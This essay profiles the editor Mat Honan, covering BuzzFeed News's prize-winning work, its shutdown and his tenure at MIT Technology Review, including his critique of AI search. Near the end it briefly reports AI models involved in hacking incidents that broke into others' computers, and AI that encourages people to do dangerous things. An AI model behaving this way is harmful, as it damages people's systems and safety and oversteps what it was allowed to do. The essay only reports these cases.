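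Alba also put questions to Leila de Lima, a senator and critic of Duterte imprisoned on drug charges she disputes. Before her arrest, Facebook users had shared pornographic images falsely said to show her. Facebook told Alba that it had removed the images and eventually blocked links to bogus reports about de Lima, but only after she was in jail. The company admitted that it had been "too idealistic". For the last part of the article, Alba went out with photographers who document the killings at night, and attended the wake of a 13-year-old boy shot by a police officer.

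The evidence is stronger on Facebook's part in Duterte's rise than in the killings. Alba shows his supporters using the site to explain deaths away. When pictures spread of a corpse left with a note naming Duterte, two supporters suggested that a Mexican drug cartel was responsible. But the article doesn't establish that particular posts led to particular deaths, though the word "fuel" in the headline might suggest that they did.

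Wallace House's *2019 Livingston Winners Announced* (2019) names Alba as the sole winner of the international prize for journalists under 35. Newhouse School's *Past Winners* also lists Alba alone for a 2019 Mirror Award, a prize for reporting on the media. Neither source mentions an editor, nor does the article. Alba was a senior technology reporter based in New York, according to Alba's website, so the story was on a subject Honan's desk covered but came from outside his bureau. He may have commissioned or supervised it, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

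Honan has a clearer connection to a second Mirror Award that year, which went to eight people for three stories about Facebook and WhatsApp, including "How WhatsApp Destroyed A Village". The winners included Mac, who had joined BuzzFeed News to work under Honan, and Dixit, who called Honan "my boss". This supports the biography's claim that members of his team won a Mirror, though it does not show that he edited the stories.

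### The Polk and the Pulitzer

BuzzFeed News won more than one George Polk Award. Melissa Segura received one for showing that a Chicago detective had framed innocent men for murder (Investigative Reporting Workshop, *First-time George Polk Award winners recognized at National Press Club*, 2018). Honan's biography more likely refers to the business award that Mac shared with Craig Silverman for a series about Facebook.

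According to Talking Biz News, the two reporters found that Facebook was slow to remove extremist material. It fired one whistleblower who had concluded that it favoured right-wing publishers, and disregarded another who described how fake accounts were undermining democracy in several countries. It also ignored 455 requests to take down an event page that urged militants to bring weapons to a protest in Wisconsin, where two people were later shot dead.

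Mac, one of the two winners, had come through Honan's team, which again links the prize to the bureau. The other winner, Silverman, had run BuzzFeed's Canadian operation before Smith made him media editor in December 2016, according to *BuzzFeed Names Fake-News Expert Craig Silverman Its First Media Editor* (Ingram, 2016). It is unknown whether Silverman later reported to Honan.

The Pulitzer is the hardest prize to connect to Honan. It honoured four stories about the camps where China was detaining Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in its Xinjiang region. Megha Rajagopalan had visited one in 2017, when China denied that the camps existed, and the government then revoked her visa. She continued reporting from London with the architect Alison Killing and the programmer Christo Buschek.

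They began with about 50,000 locations and compared censored Chinese satellite images with uncensored maps. Buschek built a tool to sort the images, and the three went through thousands of them one by one, checking many of the sites against other evidence. They identified more than 260 structures that appeared to be fortified camps. Rajagopalan also travelled to Kazakhstan and found more than two dozen former prisoners. Killing used their accounts to reconstruct the inside of one camp as a 3D model. The work was strong because it combined the images, which showed where the camps were and how big they were, with the prisoners' accounts of what happened inside, which the images could not show.

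The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek of BuzzFeed News* names only those three. When they won, Rajagopalan thanked her editor, Alex Campbell, in an interview with BuzzFeed News. In the oral history, she recalled that Smith liked the idea when she and Killing described it to him, and that his successor, Mark Schoofs, was immediately interested. USAGM's *Investigative series on Xinjiang detention camps wins Pulitzer Prize in international reporting* reports that the Open Technology Fund, which works against online censorship, helped pay for the series.

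None of these accounts mentions Honan. As an executive editor, he might have had some responsibility for the project without appearing in them, but nothing shows that he did. The press release announcing his hiring (MIT Technology Review, 2021) went slightly further than the biography, saying that "he and his teams" had published Pulitzer-winning journalism. On the available evidence, it is safer to say that his newsroom won the prize while he was one of its senior editors.

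### The end of BuzzFeed News

The newsroom had been shrinking for years by then. BuzzFeed laid off staff in 2017 and a larger number in early 2019, and closed several offices abroad. In 2018 it moved news to a separate website. Venessa Wong, a reporter there, feared this would cut the newsroom off from the main site's huge audience and its sales staff. Smith left for the New York Times in early 2020, and Schoofs, who had built the investigations team, replaced him that May (Axios, *BuzzFeed News names Mark Schoofs as its new editor-in-chief*, 2020).

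On 20 April 2023, nearly two years after Honan left, BuzzFeed's founder and chief executive, Jonah Peretti, announced that the company would shut BuzzFeed News. It would keep HuffPost, which it had acquired in 2020 and was profitable. BuzzFeed's shares were trading below $1 that afternoon. The newsroom closed on 5 May. Its last publications included a staff oral history and a final editor's note.

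## Editor in chief of MIT Technology Review since 2021

Honan moved from BuzzFeed to MIT Technology Review, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899 and covers new technologies and their effects on business, politics and society. It publishes a print magazine, a website, newsletters and podcasts, and runs conferences. Its publisher is a nonprofit company wholly owned by MIT. The magazine promises readers that its coverage is "independent of any influence, including our ownership by MIT". Its *Editorial guidelines* also require reporters to give the people and organisations they write about a chance to answer any claims, particularly negative ones.

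Advertising and events are other possible sources of pressure, besides the university. In the first issue of 2026, Honan's letter to readers faces a full-page advertisement for the AI services of Infosys, a technology consultancy. Just before the letter, a two-page advertisement promotes the magazine's own AI conference to businesses that want to profit from the technology. The staff list in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) puts advertising, events and sponsored content in separate departments from the journalists. This separation is the usual safeguard, but some of the company's departments still promote AI to executives while Honan's reporters question the claims made for it.

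### The appointment

The job opened when Wired, Honan's former magazine, hired Gideon Lichfield, MIT Technology Review's editor in chief since December 2017. Lichfield was due to start as Wired's editorial director on 22 March 2021, according to Roush's *Wired names Lichfield its editorial director* (2021). MIT Technology Review announced Honan's appointment on 19 July, and he started on 17 August.

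Honan took charge of the website, podcasts, newsletters, print magazine and any new formats. Lichfield's duties had also included live events, which the announcement of Honan's appointment did not mention. This may be only a difference in wording, since Honan has taken part in the magazine's events, but by 2026 the events had their own content director.

Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, the chief executive and publisher, considered the change from a magazine to a "digital-first media company" largely complete and wanted a bigger audience next. She praised Honan's "digital media know-how" in MIT Technology Review's announcement, which also cited the prizes won at BuzzFeed News. Honan said he wanted to help people understand the world, think differently about it and change it, and he named new technologies, science, the climate crisis and the pandemic as subjects.

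He did not name AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 16 months later, and AI has since become one of the magazine's main subjects. In early 2026, three of the ten editors and reporters with a stated beat covered AI, compared with two each for climate and biomedicine.

### Staff, newsletters and themed issues

Exactly one year after Honan started, the magazine promoted Niall Firth, who had joined before him, to executive editor in charge of the newsroom. Roush (2022) reports in *Firth named executive editor, newsroom of MIT Tech Review* that Firth was already managing the reporters and the online journalism as editorial director of digital, and had earlier been chief news editor of New Scientist. Firth worked from London and Honan from San Francisco, while the magazine's office is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. By 2026, a second executive editor, Amy Nordrum, was running operations.

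Honan also writes The Debrief, a subscriber-only newsletter about the week's technology headlines, sent every Friday. *The real story behind the biggest news in tech*, the page that advertises it, uses his name to sell subscriptions. The newsletter is close to the opposite of his social-network plan at BuzzFeed. It reaches paying readers by e-mail, so it does not depend on what Facebook or Google shows them, but it can do little to attract people who have never heard of the magazine.

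The print magazine builds many of its issues around a theme. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review introduced an issue on power, which covered electricity, AI and the influence of billionaires. It had launched an advice column called SOS that spring and invited readers to send in questions for the next issue. The January 2026 issue ran the annual list of ten breakthrough technologies alongside an interview with a *Simpsons* showrunner about the programme's supposed predictions, a photographic report on Bangladesh's garment factories and an explanation of how AI makes videos.

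Adam Rogers was then running the print side as interim director. A permanent print editor with more than 20 years in science and technology journalism arrived in the spring. Honan asked her to introduce herself to readers, and her letter, "We can do impossible things", appeared on 21 October 2026. She wrote that regular lists and infographics had already returned and that the biggest change was only beginning, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). She wanted the magazine to experiment and be "a little … audacious".

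Her first themed issue covers technologies that people have described as just around the corner for years or decades, including exercise in a pill, nuclear-powered spaceships and the decoding of animal calls. *Media Monitor* reported that the writers asked experts how far each had come and what was holding it back, and that the magazine's weekday newsletter, The Download, would cover the six main examples one at a time. This is a sensible way to cover unfulfilled promises, because the writers have to explain what has changed since the last round of excitement.

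The newsroom has also done slower investigative work under Honan. In September 2026 it published a 15-month investigation into surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border, which found that migrants had died within range of the towers. The government was planning to spend another $1 billion on the system. Honan had final responsibility for publishing the investigation, but that does not mean he reported or edited it.

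### "Curious skepticism"

Honan's letter in the January 2026 issue, "Miracles and wonders, and wondering about miracles", explains how he thinks a technology magazine should treat its subject. It starts with a 2011 complaint by Peter Thiel's venture fund that people had been promised flying cars and had got 140 characters, the maximum length of a tweet at the time. Honan agrees, and thinks the decade that followed was worse. He lists ride hailing, grocery delivery, "burrito taxis" and Yo, an app for sending people the word "yo". He writes that many of these businesses did more to coddle rich young San Franciscans than to improve the world. The most prominent start-up that seemed to be doing real science was Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud.

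He then argues that this made cynicism too easy. While investors were funding delivery apps, other people were making progress on gene editing, mRNA vaccines, carbon capture, quantum computing and "intelligent machines". Even the flying car now exists, he writes, as a small electric aircraft that takes off without a runway and is already on sale. He thinks technology can be both a force for good and "an enormous factory for hype, bullshit, and harmful ideas", so he wants the magazine to approach it with "curious skepticism" and, now and then, with wonder.

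The distinction between new business models and new science is useful, and it fits Honan's own career, much of which he spent covering new business models. His list is weaker evidence for optimism, because it puts mRNA vaccines, which doctors had already given to huge numbers of people, beside nuclear fusion, which had yet to supply any electricity grid. Being able to buy a flying car is also little evidence that many people will ever travel in one, as Honan seems to acknowledge with "good luck".

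The letter ends with problems that once looked hopeless, such as feeding a growing population, controlling infectious disease and repairing the hole in the ozone layer. Honan rightly takes them as proof that people can solve big problems, but he has picked cases that went well. The ozone layer began to recover because governments agreed to ban the chemicals destroying it, and new technology helped by supplying substitutes. His examples support a combination of invention and regulation better than they support the "build-big manifestos" of technology investors, which he says make a good point.

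In her October letter, the print editor makes a similar case. She blames technology for "forever chemicals", traffic deaths and AI that encourages people to do dangerous things, and wants to find ways to repair the damage. She and Honan evidently share an outlook, although the argument about repair is hers.

Honan writes little about AI itself in his letter. He counts it among the technologies that had been making "quiet progress" amid the nonsense, which may describe the research of the 2010s but hardly describes AI by the time he was writing. The rest of the issue is more specific. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, has a column about enthusiasts who promote before they think. Other articles cover programming agents and whether new nuclear reactors can be ready in time to power data centres, and the back page is a regular "AI Hype Index".

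Heaven also wrote the opening essay for "Hype Correction", a 2025 package of articles on how far AI had fallen short of its promoters' promises. The package was a finalist in the Online Journalism Awards. It applied Honan's "curious skepticism", but its judgements about AI are those of Heaven and the other reporters.

### AI, search and the web

In January 2025, Honan wrote a long feature about AI, *AI means the end of internet search as we've known it*. For 25 years people had typed keywords into Google and picked from a list of links. Now they could ask a full question and get an answer that AI had written from material on the web. Google was adding these answers, which it calls AI Overviews, to its results, and OpenAI and the start-up Perplexity offered their own search tools.

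He thought the new kind of search could be very useful, because people could ask complicated questions that a list of links had never answered well. But he also shared publishers' fear of a "zero-click" web, in which readers take the answer and never visit the site it came from. His example was a June 2024 phone alert from Perplexity that led to an AI-written article about a drone company belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Honan recognised the story as an exclusive that Forbes had published behind a paywall. He asked a friend who had edited the Forbes story whether Forbes had agreed to this, and it had not.

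The Forbes case shows that AI search can take a publisher's work and give it away. It is less typical of the zero-click problem, because a publisher can lose readers even when nobody copies its articles so closely. A short, accurate summary with a link to the source may satisfy most people. Copyright law might have stopped what happened to Forbes, but it probably protects publishers much less against a summary of the facts.

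Honan also worried about accuracy. Language models make things up, and they can give different people different answers to the same question, so readers may no longer have a common set of sources to check. He acknowledged a personal interest in the subject, as an editor who wants people to visit his publication.

Later evidence has mostly supported his fears about traffic. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported on the browsing of 900 American adults. Those who saw an AI summary on Google were less likely to click through to other websites, and only 1% of searches led to a click on the link in the summary, according to 404 Media's *Google's AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain*. The difference in clicks could partly reflect the questions people were asking, since some need only a short answer. That objection applies less to the 1% figure, which shows that the links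 in Google's summaries send publishers very few readers. Another study, which Futurism cited in 2026, found that people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared.

By May 2026 Google had gone further and introduced a search bar that returns AI-written answers instead of links. On Point covered the change in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* Honan's headline now looks less like a forecast than it did in January 2025. The change also makes paid newsletters such as The Debrief more important to publishers, since Google cannot summarise an e-mail that only subscribers receive.

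Honan interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in December 2023, when the company released the first version of Gemini, its family of AI models. The magazine published an edited transcript, so it reveals more about Pichai's views than Honan's. In the search feature a year later, Honan quoted Pichai as calling AI Overviews one of the most positive changes Google had made to search in a long time. Honan agreed that users could benefit, but he gave much more weight to what publishers could lose.

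### Risk and the use of AI in newsrooms

On 21 May 2026, Honan, Heaven and the AI reporter Grace Huckins discussed how AI might enter the physical world, in a conversation that MIT Technology Review recorded for subscribers and MIT alumni. They talked about "world models", systems meant to learn how objects and places behave. AI companies hope these systems will overcome the limits of models trained mainly on text.

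Honan has said little in public about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In his January letter he warns about hype and the power of large companies, and in his search feature he warns about false answers and lost readers. He doesn't discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI in either piece.

In September 2026, subscribers sent more questions to an online event about extinction than the half-hour session could cover. The magazine's AI editor and reporters answered more of them in an article that its Japanese edition published as *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI destroy humanity?").

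That month the magazine also examined why the heads of rival AI companies had suddenly united behind a call to slow development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the proposal, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it. In an analysis that appeared in Japanese as *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, the magazine asked whether they wanted to reduce the danger or protect their companies' reputations. It argued that the hacking incidents behind the alarm involved badly trained models, not overly clever ones. This is a fair reason to doubt the companies' motives, but it is not very reassuring, because a badly trained model that can break into other people's computers is still dangerous. Honan has not publicly adopted the argument or the suspicion of the companies.

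He has also said little about how journalists should use AI in their own work. He objected to Perplexity, a technology company, repackaging a newsroom's reporting without permission, but that objection does not settle whether a newsroom might use similar tools on its own reporting.
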